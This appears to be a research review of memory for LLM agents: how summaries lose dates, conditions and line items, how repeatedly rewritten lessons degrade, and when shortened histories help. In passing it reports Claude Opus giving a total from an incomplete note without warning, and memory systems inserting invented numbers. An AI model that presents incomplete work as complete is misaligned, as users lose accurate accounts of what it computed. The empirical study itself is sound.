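Tiered compression scored more than twice as high as truncation on factual questions but hardly better on questions about time. Kyrkewood traces this to the prompt, which asks for facts about the speakers, causes, decisions and plans but doesn't mention dates. In one example, a woman named Caroline says she went to a support group on 7 May and spoke for about ten minutes. The gist included the group and her coming-out story but not the date or duration. When a sentence was added to the prompt, the gist included both.

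Across all the conversations, the added sentence raised the share of time expressions kept word for word from 3% to 62%. The shares for names (8%) and events (5%) barely changed. Those shares are also low, so this count alone doesn't show that the gist was losing mainly dates. The accuracy scores are better evidence. The added sentence tripled accuracy on questions about time, with gains in all ten conversations, and did not lower accuracy on other types of question.

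The repair was partial. On the two conversations that Kyrkewood also tested in full, the model answered 74.5% of questions about time correctly. Some of the remaining gap must come from sessions that the system deleted. A preserved phrase such as "last Tuesday" is also useless unless the reader knows when the person said it.

The right instruction is not always enough to preserve a detail, though Kyrkewood's result could suggest otherwise. Yu and colleagues' summary prompt asked for dates, but "mid-March" was still lost. Their summaries had about 100 tokens per session, so the model had to choose between the things it was told to keep.

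### A wrong total that nobody can correct

A summary can cause trouble by preserving a wrong answer. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026), another study by an independent researcher, tests whether a model can recover from such an error after its conversation has been compressed.

One problem involves 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2. The notebooks cost $28 and the pens $18, so the total is $46. During the conversation, someone mentions a note with a pen subtotal of $27, and the model concludes that the total is $28 + $27 = $55. A later session starts with only a short memory of the first. The user points out that the pen subtotal is wrong and asks for the corrected total, without giving the correct figure.

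If the memory contains only a total of $55, the model can only repeat that figure or say that it can't determine the correct one, because the line items can't be recovered from a total. If the memory lists the notebooks and pens with their prices instead, the model can work out the correct total, $46.

Kwon ran 32 arithmetic problems of this kind three times each with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. The model found the true total in 99% of trials when the note listed the line items, but never when the note gave only the conclusion. It also never found the total when Kwon padded the conclusion with neutral filler to at least the length of the list, so the difference came from the note's content rather than its length. Grok 4.3, a much stronger model, gave almost identical results on a smaller set of problems.

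Kwon then compared the note containing a wrong total with an empty note. The table shows how often each model gave a wrong answer. The last column shows how often each model entered the old wrong total in a separate test that, like many software tools, required it to enter a number.

| Model | Wrong answer, note with the wrong total | Wrong answer, empty note | Old total entered when a number was required |
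|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93% | 54% | – |
| DeepSeek-chat | 86% | 3% | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 57% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 0% | 49% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 85% |

For four of the eight models, the note was worse than no note, because they answered from it instead of replying that they could not tell. The other four declined with or without the note when they could reply freely, but mostly entered the old total when they had to supply a number. When the note was empty and a number was required, none of the six models tested entered the old total, although they often entered another wrong number.

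These results apply only when the stored conclusion is wrong, which Kwon arranged in every trial. A note with a correct total would be useful. The planted errors may also be a harsher test than natural ones. When Llama made its own mistakes on ten longer problems, it declined to answer in all ten cases once the line items were gone. Still, memory systems did store false claims in the HaluMem tests.

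### How well the one-line remedy works

Kwon's remedy is a short instruction to the model that writes the memory notes. It asks for "every given fact, quantity, and unit needed to recompute the answer" and tells the model not to present its conclusion as established. Three models working from notes written by Llama answered correctly in 49% to 88% of trials, lowest on logic puzzles and highest on arithmetic. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the notes and answered, it solved all 32 arithmetic problems.

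An ordinary running summary, made with the LangChain library, reached 91% when Sonnet both wrote it and answered from it, only three problems fewer than with the remedy. In a smaller comparison with Llama answering, replacing Llama with Sonnet as the writer raised the running summary's arithmetic score from 38% to 88% but lowered Mem0's from 25% to 12%. Mem0's memories contained dozens of numbers that had never appeared in the conversation, and Sonnet added more of them than Llama did. The line items were often still there, but the answering model had to find them among the invented numbers.

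Keeping individual items in a summary works only if they all fit. In Kwon's test, a 600-character note could list 14 purchases, and Sonnet and Opus always found the right total. With 16 purchases, the note held only 15, and every answer was wrong. Opus added up the 15 listed and gave the result without any warning. When the note included a line stating how many of the original items it contained, Opus pointed out the gap or declined to answer in 94 of 96 trials, while Llama flagged the gap in only 6 of 96.

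The summariser must also recognise which details matter. In a more realistic test, Llama summarised conversations of about 25 turns in which a dull rule, such as a rate or an exemption, determined an amount of money. With ordinary summaries, GPT-4o-mini corrected the amount in 46% of cases at the longest summary length and in none at the shortest. When Llama was told to keep whatever a recalculation needs, GPT-4o-mini corrected the amount in 56% to 82% of cases across summary lengths.

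Kwon found the same pattern in real booking dialogues. When the memory kept only a mistaken confirmation of a time, no model recovered the right one. When it kept the user's own sentence, Opus recovered the right time in 97% of cases and Llama in 46%. In tests of a customer-service agent that exchanges products, the strongest models usually passed the case to a human when they could. Without that option, GPT-5.4 made the wrong exchange in 79% of trials and Grok 4.3 in 92%, while Opus mostly refused.

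### From single facts to conditions and rates

Almost all of these questions ask for a fact that somebody stated. LongMemEval's questions that combine several sessions come closest to testing for a pattern, but their answers depend on a few statements rather than on how often something happened. Wu and colleagues found that storing short extracted facts improved accuracy on these questions but lowered it overall. A list of facts may help a model that has to gather several items.

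*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to behavioural patterns, because one of its tests uses habits that depend on a condition. A character called Thorne, for instance, starts building miniature clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. One memory system recorded that he builds them and keeps a motivation chart, but not the threshold. When asked whether he would start one at 5 out of 10, the model answered that he probably would not but might tinker. In a harder version, the habit, the condition and the link between them appear in three separate sentences, and all four systems tested compressed the text too far. The summary in the noodle example also lost its condition. This kind of loss should be more common with behavioural logs, where nobody writes the condition down.

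Garg and colleagues also tested whether a system can hold several compatible preferences at once, such as a liking for both fedoras and beanies. Most failures came from the search, which returned only some of the hats. The researchers had expected systems to treat such preferences as contradictions and overwrite the older one. Other questions were about someone the memory did not cover. When the search returned more entries, the answering model sometimes wrote that it did not remember the person and then answered from someone else's habits.

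Kwon's finding about line items applies only in part to patterns. For a pattern, the equivalent of line items is a set of counts, such as noodles on 16 of 20 early-meeting days. A reader can check and update these counts, unlike the bare claim that someone likes noodles before meetings. A rate is also less affected by gaps than a total is. Losing one of those 20 days at random would leave the rate at 79% or 84%, whereas losing one purchase of 16 made every sum wrong. But summaries don't lose days at random. If a summariser records only noteworthy days, it will omit days when the habit did not appear, and the rate will be too high. Kwon did not test answers that depend on evidence spread over many entries, and expects the remedy to be weaker there.

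Guessing questions in advance probably works less well for patterns that span many sessions. EPC writes its questions one session at a time, and a single session gives a model little reason to ask how often something happens across fifty. On LoCoMo, EPC's advantage over the ordinary summary was 0.06 for factual questions and only 0.02 for questions that require inference. But Kyrkewood's lost dates do matter for patterns, because without them a reader can't tell a current habit from one that ended two months ago.

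Storing whole conversations instead of summaries does not solve the problem by itself. Garg and colleagues tested a system that stores full conversations and searches them. It did best on habits that hold only under certain conditions, because the stored text kept those conditions, and worst on questions that require several scattered entries, because the search had to find every one.

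## What repeated rewriting does to a memory

Most of the summaries in those tests were compressed only once. Many memory systems for agents instead have a model reread and rewrite its notes after every few tasks to include what just happened. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied the effect of such rewriting over hundreds of updates. The interaction history here is an agent's own attempts at tasks, and the pattern to find is a lesson that will help with new ones. For example, an agent in a simulated kitchen might note that it can wash a dish at the sink without putting it down first.

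### One pass, separate groups or a stream

Zhang and colleagues used several existing test environments. ALFWorld has household tasks in a text-only home, ScienceWorld has simple experiments, WebShop simulates an online shop, and AppWorld has everyday errands in simulated apps. The notes came from memory systems published by other researchers. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) turns attempts into step-by-step procedures, ACE keeps a list of short tips, and Dynamic Cheatsheet rewrites one document after every attempt.

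The same records could reach the note-writing model in different ways:

- In a single pass, the model reads all the records at once.
- By group, it reads the records for each type of task separately, and the researchers join the resulting notes.
- In a stream, it reads the records in batches and updates its notes after each batch.

In a stream, the model therefore has access only to its notes and the latest batch. During testing, the agent received all the notes, so a failed search cannot explain its mistakes.

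On ALFWorld, notes rewritten batch by batch scored 17 to 38 points lower than notes written in a single pass over the same records. Notes written separately for each group of tasks did better than notes written from all task types together. With batch-by-batch rewriting, the notes also got worse faster when batches mixed task types than when each batch had only one type.

### The ARC-AGI Stream test

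It is hard to tell from household tasks exactly where a lesson went wrong, so Zhang and colleagues built ARC-AGI Stream, a long series of puzzles based on ARC-AGI, a well-known set of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver reads pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and writes a short Python program that applies it.

Each rule combines one of six "families" with one of seven "skills". The family determines which objects in the grid matter, such as the largest object, the objects of one colour or the objects inside a frame, and the skill determines what happens to them, such as recolouring, shifting or hollowing out. Because the researchers know the family of every puzzle, they can check whether a note combines puzzles that don't belong together.

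The agent has one store for records, each a puzzle with its solution, and another for lessons. It can keep a record, delete an entry, or consolidate some records into a lesson. Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of agent. The first had to consolidate in every round and lost the records afterwards, the second could choose between the actions, and the third could only keep and delete records. The agents learned from correct solutions in some runs and from their own attempts in others.

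### How usefulness rises and then falls

In ScienceWorld, where updates came in batches of four attempts, scores peaked around step 20 and then declined until step 100 at every memory size the researchers tried. In WebShop, an agent using AWM's notes scored 0.64 when the notes came from 8 examples and 0.20 when they came from 128, which is also what an agent with no memory scored.

A single bad note can cause much of the damage. The last of eight procedures in one AWM memory for WebShop was to go to the next page of results until a suitable item appeared. It didn't define "suitable", so the agent kept turning pages. When Zhang and colleagues removed this procedure, GPT-5.4-mini's perfect purchases rose from 7 to 14 out of 50, and its clicks on "next" fell from 421 to 181.

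Another experiment tested whether a good memory stays good after repeated rewriting. GPT-5.4 wrote ten notes for ALFWorld in one pass, and GPT-5-nano then rewrote the whole memory 200 times as new records arrived. Qwen3.5-27B completed 41 of 48 tasks with the original notes, 22 with the final notes and 19 with no memory. Of the 38 final notes, 21 opened with nearly the same advice about switching on a desk lamp, which mattered in only 8 tasks. The rewriting had also removed a useful note that cooling and cleaning are simpler than heating.

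Even if a detail has a 99% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has only about a 13% chance of surviving 200 (0.99²⁰⁰). However, GPT-5-nano is a much weaker model than GPT-5.4, so part of the fall in this experiment may come from the change of model.

Stronger models were also affected. Zhang and colleagues let four of them manage their own memory in OpenCode, a general coding agent, at maximum reasoning effort. The models could freely edit or delete notes. The table shows the percentage of 50 test puzzles each model solved.

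| | No memory | Best score | Step of best score | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 32 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 64 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 128 | 18 |

All four agents declined from their best score, but only two ended below their score without memory, and Claude Sonnet 5 ended 8 points above its own. The best score is also partly luck, because it is the highest of several noisy measurements. GPT-5.5's best was one puzzle better than its result without memory. Comparing the first and last columns is safer. They average 42% and 39%, so after 400 steps these agents had on average gained nothing from their notes.

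The same caution applies to the researchers' comparison of seven published memory systems. They measured the drop from each system's best score to its last, which can never be negative, so small drops mean little. In WebShop with Claude Sonnet 5, the drops ranged from 0 to 7.6 points. Some drops in other settings are too large to be noise, such as ACE's 50-point fall on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini.

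The length of the notes doesn't explain the decline. When Zhang and colleagues padded the input with other puzzles, from about 99,000 tokens to 790,000, accuracy fell by less than 4 points.

### Puzzles that GPT-5.4 had already solved

In the paper's best-known result, GPT-5.4 did worse with memory on 19 puzzles it had already solved without any. The researchers streamed the puzzles through the updating process with the correct solution each time, so every record was useful, but after ten rounds GPT-5.4 solved only 10 of the 19, or 52.6%. (The abstract gives a failure rate of 54% and the main text 46%. The 54% seems to be the success rate.) When the model wrote its notes from all 19 solutions at once, it solved 18 or 19 of the puzzles, even after 50 refresh rounds.

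In one example, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles from all six families ten times and ended up with a single note, which was to treat the largest object as a frame, delete everything outside it and hollow out whatever was inside. A new puzzle only required deleting every object of one colour. GPT-5.4 followed the note and returned an empty grid. Without the note, it solved the puzzle with an eight-line program.

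The drop from 100% to 52.6% overstates the damage, though. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times, notes from a single pass led to 70.0% and streamed notes to 55.8%, a gap of about 14 points.

The starting point of 100% was also too high, because some of the original solutions were lucky. The researchers later collected the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved without memory in at least half of ten runs. If it had always solved 19 of them and solved the other 14 half the time, it would have averaged 79%. It actually averaged 58.5%, so it can't have solved all 19 reliably.

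| 33 puzzles, ten runs | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5% | 33 |
| Notes after 1 round | 55.1% | 22 |
| Notes after 10 rounds | 38.5% | 20 |

This larger test is better evidence that the notes did harm. The 33 in the first row follows from how the researchers chose the puzzles. But a model that solves a puzzle half the time would fail it ten times in a row only about once in a thousand, so chance can't explain the 11 puzzles it never solved.

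Average accuracy barely changed after the first round, even though results on individual puzzles changed a lot. The 22 puzzles that GPT-5.4 still solved must have had an average success rate of about 83%, up from at most 63% without memory. The notes therefore made most of the puzzles easier and the rest impossible.

### Which part of the update does the damage

A streamed update can lose information in several ways. The model may leave something out when it first turns a record into a lesson, a faulty earlier note may influence the next one, or the model may spoil an existing note by editing it. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by limiting what GPT-5.4 could do or see during each update. The model had to update its notes after every puzzle and was scored on new puzzles after 400 updates.

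| What the model could do with its notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite (the usual method) | 43.2% |
| Only add, with earlier notes visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete, but not rewrite | 64.0% |
| Only add, with earlier notes hidden | 70.0% |
| Raw records with no notes | 76.6% |

With no memory at all, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6%, so the usual method kept less than an eighth of the benefit of the raw records.

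The paper states that a ban on rewriting recovers most of the lost accuracy, but this depends on whether deletion is still allowed. A ban that allowed deletion recovered 20.8 of the 33.4 points lost. A ban on both recovered only 6.8, probably because wrong notes then stayed in the memory permanently. Hiding the earlier notes while keeping both bans recovered another 20 points. Rewriting and the influence of earlier notes therefore seem to do about equally serious damage.

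The exact sizes are uncertain because the middle three rows look like single runs on 50 puzzles, while the first and last are averages of ten runs. With eight puzzles per update instead of one, hiding the earlier notes no longer helped. The model also couldn't see which lessons it had already written, so it stored almost five times as many entries and eventually filled its context window.

The remaining gap between 70.0% and 76.6% may not come from summarising at all, because the raw records in the last row contained working code. When the records described the solutions in ordinary language, GPT-5.4 scored 70.4%, about the same as with lessons it wrote once and never revised. In this test, then, writing lessons barely lowered the score as long as the model didn't revise them.

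Changing the solver's instructions also helped. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic search to find a prompt that raised accuracy with the degraded notes from 47.9% to 66.3%. This prompt instructed the model to treat any note as a tentative hint and ignore it if it conflicted with the examples.

### How lessons go wrong

Some lessons go wrong because the model groups the wrong records together. When GPT-5.4 had to consolidate eight new puzzles at every step, it often merged puzzles from different families. It could tell the families apart, since it eventually held examples of all six when it was free to keep records, but this took 71 steps and 568 puzzles. In one note about objects inside a frame, the model wrote that the solver should find an object of the same shape outside the frame and copy its colour into the centre of the inner object. This rule mixes steps from two other families,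 and no puzzle worked that way. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) reports a similar problem in other agent memories, where a model combined individually plausible facts into a claim that the history did not support.

A model can also invent a whole family. In a run that included failed attempts, two of GPT-5.4's five final notes described letter-like shapes with strokes that had to be moved. The researchers traced this hallucinated pattern to a line that kept appearing in the agent's own failed programs.

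Lessons also lose the conditions under which they apply. One note on frame puzzles originally listed mirroring the objects inside as a step that was sometimes needed. A later version replaced mirroring with recolouring, and the last version replaced recolouring with shifting. Each version suited the puzzles the model had just seen. In ScienceWorld, one note contained the tip that a lighter, fire or oven may be needed to change the state of a substance, which is bad advice if the task is to freeze it.

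Advice stored without the condition it depends on interferes with similar tasks. Zhang and colleagues built a memory from ALFWorld tasks in which the agent only has to move an object. The more often the model consolidated this memory, the worse the agent did on tasks in which it had to clean the object first. The lunch summary that left out the early meetings was also missing its condition.

A model that keeps seeing similar tasks can write lessons that are too narrow. In an experiment that repeated puzzles from one family, GPT-5.4 kept solving those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations. In ALFWorld, ACE produced a note to put a hot mug straight into the cabinet, although other tasks of this type end at a countertop or a shelf.

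A note's vote count may not show that the note has changed. ExpeL, another memory system, adds a vote to a rule whenever the model agrees with it or edits it. Its top rule had 28 votes when it gave specific advice on examining an object under a lamp. After many edits, it had 99 votes but said little more than that the agent should choose actions that advance its current goal. Most of those votes were for earlier versions, so the total was not a useful measure of support for the final wording.

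### Raw records as the baseline to beat

Zhang and colleagues argue that anyone who proposes a memory made of lessons should compare it with the records the lessons came from. In their own comparison, they use "raw" somewhat loosely for the records outside ARC-AGI Stream. On AppWorld, for example, the records were summaries that Qwen3.5-27B had written, one for each attempt, though no model merged or rewrote them afterwards.

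The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in six of the seven comparisons on AppWorld and ALFWorld.

| | No memory | All records | ACE with correct solutions | ACE | AWM | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 76 | 65 | 68 | 68 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 57 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 60 | 74 | 68 | 64 |
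| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 90 | 85 | 79 | 65 | 58 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 52 | 81 | 56 | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 83 | 73 | 81 | 81 |

On ALFWorld, the records beat every consolidated memory, usually by a wide margin. Over four repeats of this test, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 91% with the records and 75% with ACE. The results on AppWorld are less clear. With Qwen3.5-27B, ACE did best when it was given the correct solutions, but only by 3 tasks out of 100. With Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE beat the records by 8 points, and the records did slightly worse than no memory. One explanation for the difference is that ALFWorld's household tasks repeat the same few procedures, so an earlier example can almost be copied.

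Some other results also favour consolidation if it happens rarely. After 400 puzzles in ARC-AGI Stream, GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% when it had to consolidate after every puzzle and 59.0% when it could wait for 32 puzzles. The model can group examples better when it sees more of them at once.

It is less clear how much agents gain from deciding for themselves when to consolidate. According to the paper's abstract, agents with that choice were twice as accurate as those forced to consolidate, but the ten-run repeats with GPT-5.4 don't support this. With one puzzle per update, agents with the choice scored 49.0% and the others 43.2%. With 8 and 32 puzzles per update, agents with the choice scored 8.0 and 3.6 points lower.

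When agents had the choice, they filled their record store to its limit and wrote few lessons. The records alone provided nearly all the gain, and lessons alone never did better than no memory. Adding lessons to the records gained a few more points at each check, so a small set of them may still be worth keeping.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping every record can't be a permanent solution, because the history keeps growing and its lessons are hard to combine. In their tests, 400 puzzles with solutions took up about 250,000 tokens. At that rate, a million-token context window would fill after about 1,600 puzzles. Accuracy did not fall as raw records piled up over 400 steps in ARC-AGI Stream, so the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) is too broad when it concludes from the study that harm grows with the amount written to memory.

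### Later methods

Some researchers have since tried to make consolidation safer by controlling when it happens. The system in *MEMOIR* (2026) merges notes only if a group of judge models finds that the evidence needed to answer questions will survive. This should prevent some losses, but the check can only protect evidence for anticipated questions.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, instead score each lesson by whether it helps. When an agent has used several lessons on a task, their system, BEAM, repeats the task with one lesson left out at a time. If the agent succeeds with a lesson and fails without it, the lesson gets credit. BEAM also takes into account how much evidence there is. In the simplest version of this idea, a lesson with s successes and f failures gets an estimated value of

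(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

A lesson that worked the only time an agent used it scores 0.67, and one that worked 97 times out of 100 scores 0.96. A plain success rate would rank the first lesson higher. BEAM goes further and uses a small trained model to estimate each lesson's value for the current task.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, BEAM averaged 53.4% on five sets of reasoning and coding problems, compared with 48.2% for no memory and 49.5% for the best rival. Its lead over no memory generally grew later in the stream, the reverse of the decline that Zhang and colleagues observed. But BEAM also samples several attempts at each task, which may account for part of the lead. None of the six methods compared put raw records in the model's input, so these results don't show how BEAM compares with doing that.

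*DENSE* (2026) does report better results from organised notes than from raw records, but for an agent retrying a task with feedback on its earlier run. Across four models, notes on that run led to results 3.4 to 13.9 points better than letting the agent reflect on the raw record. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because the notes cover a few attempts at the same task and no model has to keep rewriting them.

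Other systems keep the records and the lessons in separate stores, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. BehaviorMem similarly separates counted facts from inferred claims. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026), consolidation changes the agent's notes but never its recorded history. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, includes a setting that protects word-for-word records from the step that repairs contradictions.

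In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the link between the two stores helps. Their system, WikiTrace, writes up to three lessons from each past run and never changes them. Each lesson links to a short analysis of the run and to the full record. The agent starts with all the lessons and can open the record if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run.

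| Memory | Average score on eight test sets |
|---|---|
| None | 79.5 |
| Three earlier memory systems | 80.3 to 81.7 |
| WikiTrace's lessons without the records | 87.0 |
| WikiTrace's lessons with the records | 90.2 |

Most of the gain came from the lessons alone, which fits the finding that lessons do little harm if they are not rewritten. The records added 3.2 points, and the cost per task rose by 17%. The gain is not much larger than the variation between runs, but WikiTrace scored higher on all eight sets. In the three text-based environments, the agent opened a record in 22% of its runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones.

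Lee and colleagues also counted how often an agent failed a task that it had usually solved without memory. This happened in 4.5% of cases with WikiTrace and 6.5% with the lessons alone. An agent that tried again without memory failed in 9.7% of cases. A study that uses a single successful run as its baseline will therefore find some apparent damage even if the memory has no effect.

In one ALFWorld example, ExpeL produced a rule that a lamp task was complete once the object was next to the lit lamp. The agent followed the rule and failed, although it could solve the task without memory. The source record contradicted the rule, but ExpeL had not given the agent that record.

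No agent in the main comparison received only the raw records, so it doesn't show how much the lessons add to them. The test sets were also small, with at most 54 past runs each, or about 160 lessons. WikiTrace puts every lesson in the agent's input, and Lee and colleagues don't say how an agent should find the right ones when there are too many to fit.

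## Tasks where a shortened history works better

Zhang and colleagues' agents mostly did best when they kept their raw records, but on some tasks models do worst with the complete record. One explanation is that a shortened history helps when the task depends on a small state that can be specified in advance, or when the old record pulls the model towards a bad answer. A shortened history should hurt when the answer is a rate or a condition that nobody thought to store. Five studies allow a partial test of this explanation.

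### A ledger that changes at every turn

The largest gap comes from CDR-Stream, a set of 100-turn conversations that Şenol (2026) built for *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*. Each conversation is about a budget, the stock in several warehouses, the volumes in laboratory containers or a chain of project deadlines. In every turn, the user reports events, such as a delivery or a correction, and asks one question about the current state. A solver program tracks the events and computes the correct answer. The task is state tracking, like the cups and balls in LEAPS.

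For example, the user reports in turn 7 that warehouse B has received 40 crates of part X and asks in turn 8 how many the warehouse now holds. In one version of the test, the model's input is the whole dialogue, including its own earlier answers, with no sign of which were wrong. In the other, the input is only the current ledger and the new message.

Şenol adjusted the difficulty for each model so that it could answer most of the easier questions when asked them one at a time. The table shows the share of correct answers over 30 conversations per model.

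| | Dialogue, turns 1–5 | Dialogue, turns 6–20 | Dialogue, turns 21–100 | Ledger, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Some conversations get harder partway through, which could explain part of a fall in accuracy. But in the scenario where the questions stay easy throughout, accuracy over turns 21 to 100 was only 0.10 to 0.14 with the dialogue, compared with 0.82 to 0.86 with the ledger.

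Şenol calls the ledger a verified state summary. The solver that computes the right answers also printed the ledger, so the ledger could not omit a delivery or contain a wrong total. Summaries written by a model have no such guarantee. In Kwon's tests, a note that left out one purchase of 16 made every total wrong, and a model that updates its own ledger 100 times has many chances to make such a mistake. Şenol expects model-written summaries to do less well and treats the result as an upper reference.

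The ledger also cuts the input at turn 100 from tens of thousands of tokens to a few hundred, removes the model's earlier replies, and does the bookkeeping in advance, all at the same time. A version with only the user's messages would have helped to separate the effects of these changes, but Şenol did not run one. The dialogue still contained every event, so the collapse happened because the model failed to use the information.

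The three models are also fairly weak by the standards of late 2026. Even the hardest single questions were too easy to test a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, but this doesn't show whether it could keep the books for 100 turns.

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, but a user would have had little warning. Agreement between its repeated answers to the same question fell only from 0.79 to 0.64, and the wording of those answers became more alike.

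### The model's own earlier replies

A separate experiment by Şenol isolates one of the three changes. It uses 48 school mathematics problems, each split into four to nine pieces that the user reveals one per turn. The model receives either the whole dialogue or only the user's messages, so the shorter version keeps everything the user said.

GPT-4o-mini solved 90% of the problems when the history left out its own replies and 69% when it included them. Including the replies lowered Mistral-7B's score from 35% to 6%, often because the model kept replying that it needed more information after the last piece had arrived. Llama-4 Scout's score fell from 96% to 85%, a difference that could be due to chance.

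Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, using newer models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. They took finished conversations of the same piece-by-piece kind, replaced all the earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. Over 2,973 conversations in six kinds of task, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577.

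This average is small because large gains on some tasks offset large losses on others. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that require the model to call software functions and fell by 0.13 on programming tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 lost 0.15 on average, while the other four models gained. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Programming scores probably fell partly because the earlier replies held draft code that the model needed for its final version.

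Shorter input doesn't explain the gains. On 264 of the conversations, Li and colleagues also repeated the neutral text until it matched the word count of each original reply. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short text.

Researchers replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. The result improved at 31% of the positions, stayed the same at 58% and got worse at 11%. How close a reply was to the end made almost no difference, so a simple rule such as deleting the oldest replies would not single out the harmful ones. Some of the changes were also luck, since only 43 of 60 selected replacements had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

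### Searching for a hidden peak

An agent's earlier attempts can also limit what it tries next. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave models 48 queries to find the best solution in three artificial tasks:

- HillSearch asks for the highest point of a hidden curve between 0 and 10. The model chooses a point and learns the curve's height there. Seven low hills surround one tall peak that is very narrow.
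- TreeSearch asks for the highest-valued point in a branching network. Some branches start well and then level off, while others start low and climb steadily.
- MaxSatSearch asks for the best setting of 15 on-off variables. Two thirds of the score depends on getting four particular variables right together, and a partly correct guess gives no hint.

The table compares the usual method, which keeps the whole transcript in the input, with one that replaces the transcript with a summary at regular intervals. It shows the average reward for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, as a share of the best possible result. The last row is for a program of a few lines that first tries a wide range of options and then searches near the best result or, in TreeSearch, favours branches that have given high rewards.

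| | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| 2 summaries | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| 3 summaries | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 4 summaries | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 6 summaries | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Simple program | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

Every summary setting beat the transcript on every task, but none did as well as the simple program. The gains over the transcript also held on average across 50 more versions of each task.

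JafariRaviz and colleagues suggest that a long transcript makes the model stick to its early attempts. In one failed HillSearch run, Qwen2.5-7B spread its first six queries over the curve and made the other 42 near low hills. In TreeSearch, it usually followed the first branch it entered all the way to the end.

These summaries are unusual, though, because they lose none of the results. A fixed template, rather than a model, lists every query with its outcome. For HillSearch, it also sorts the queries by position and marks the unexplored gaps. The template then includes a statement that the model is a new agent taking over from one that "was terminated", and a question about whether that agent got stuck. The gain could come from removing the model's own stated reasons, arranging the results better, or advising the model to reconsider. Adding the sorted list and the advice to the full transcript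 would help separate these explanations.

Another of their experiments supports the idea that early attempts are the problem. They split the 48 queries among four separate runs of 12, which shared no results and received no advice, and took the best answer. On the 50 further versions, this method scored 0.37, 0.84 and 0.59 on the three tasks, about the same as four summaries (0.36, 0.81 and 0.57). Using the whole transcript scored 0.23, 0.66 and 0.42.

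An ideal searcher would gain nothing from such a split, since a single run could make all the same queries. If q(x) is the chance of success with a budget x, then p separate runs do better than one when

1 − (1 − q(x/p))ᵖ > q(x)

Suppose a model succeeds 40% of the time with 48 queries and 32% of the time with 24. Two independent runs of 24 queries would succeed at least once 1 − 0.68², or 54%, of the time. Extending a single run from 24 to 48 queries adds only 8 percentage points, so the model does better if it discards its history after 24 queries and starts again.

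### Eighty rounds of grievances

In repeated two-player games, the earlier history contains the other player's behaviour as well as the model's own. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds in four games where each player gains by acting selfishly but both do worse if both do so. They varied how many past rounds the players could see, from 0 to 80, and tested seven openly downloadable models, including Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B.

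Cooperation was usually rare with no history, highest with a few rounds, and lower with more. It fell between two and 80 rounds of history in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. The drop ranged from 3 points (Mistral-7B in the Trust Game) to 85 points (GPT-OSS-120B in the same game). In the other ten, cooperation stayed high at both lengths.

To test whether the history's length or its content was responsible, Liu and colleagues always showed the players 80 rounds of the Trust Game but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves for the five models in this control.

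| | No history | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2 | 50.8 | 6.9 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.6 | 45.0 | 2.2 | 87.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.4 | 51.2 | 9.5 | 84.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.5 | 37.8 | 34.8 | 45.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 2.9 | 28.7 | 3.4 | 36.3 |

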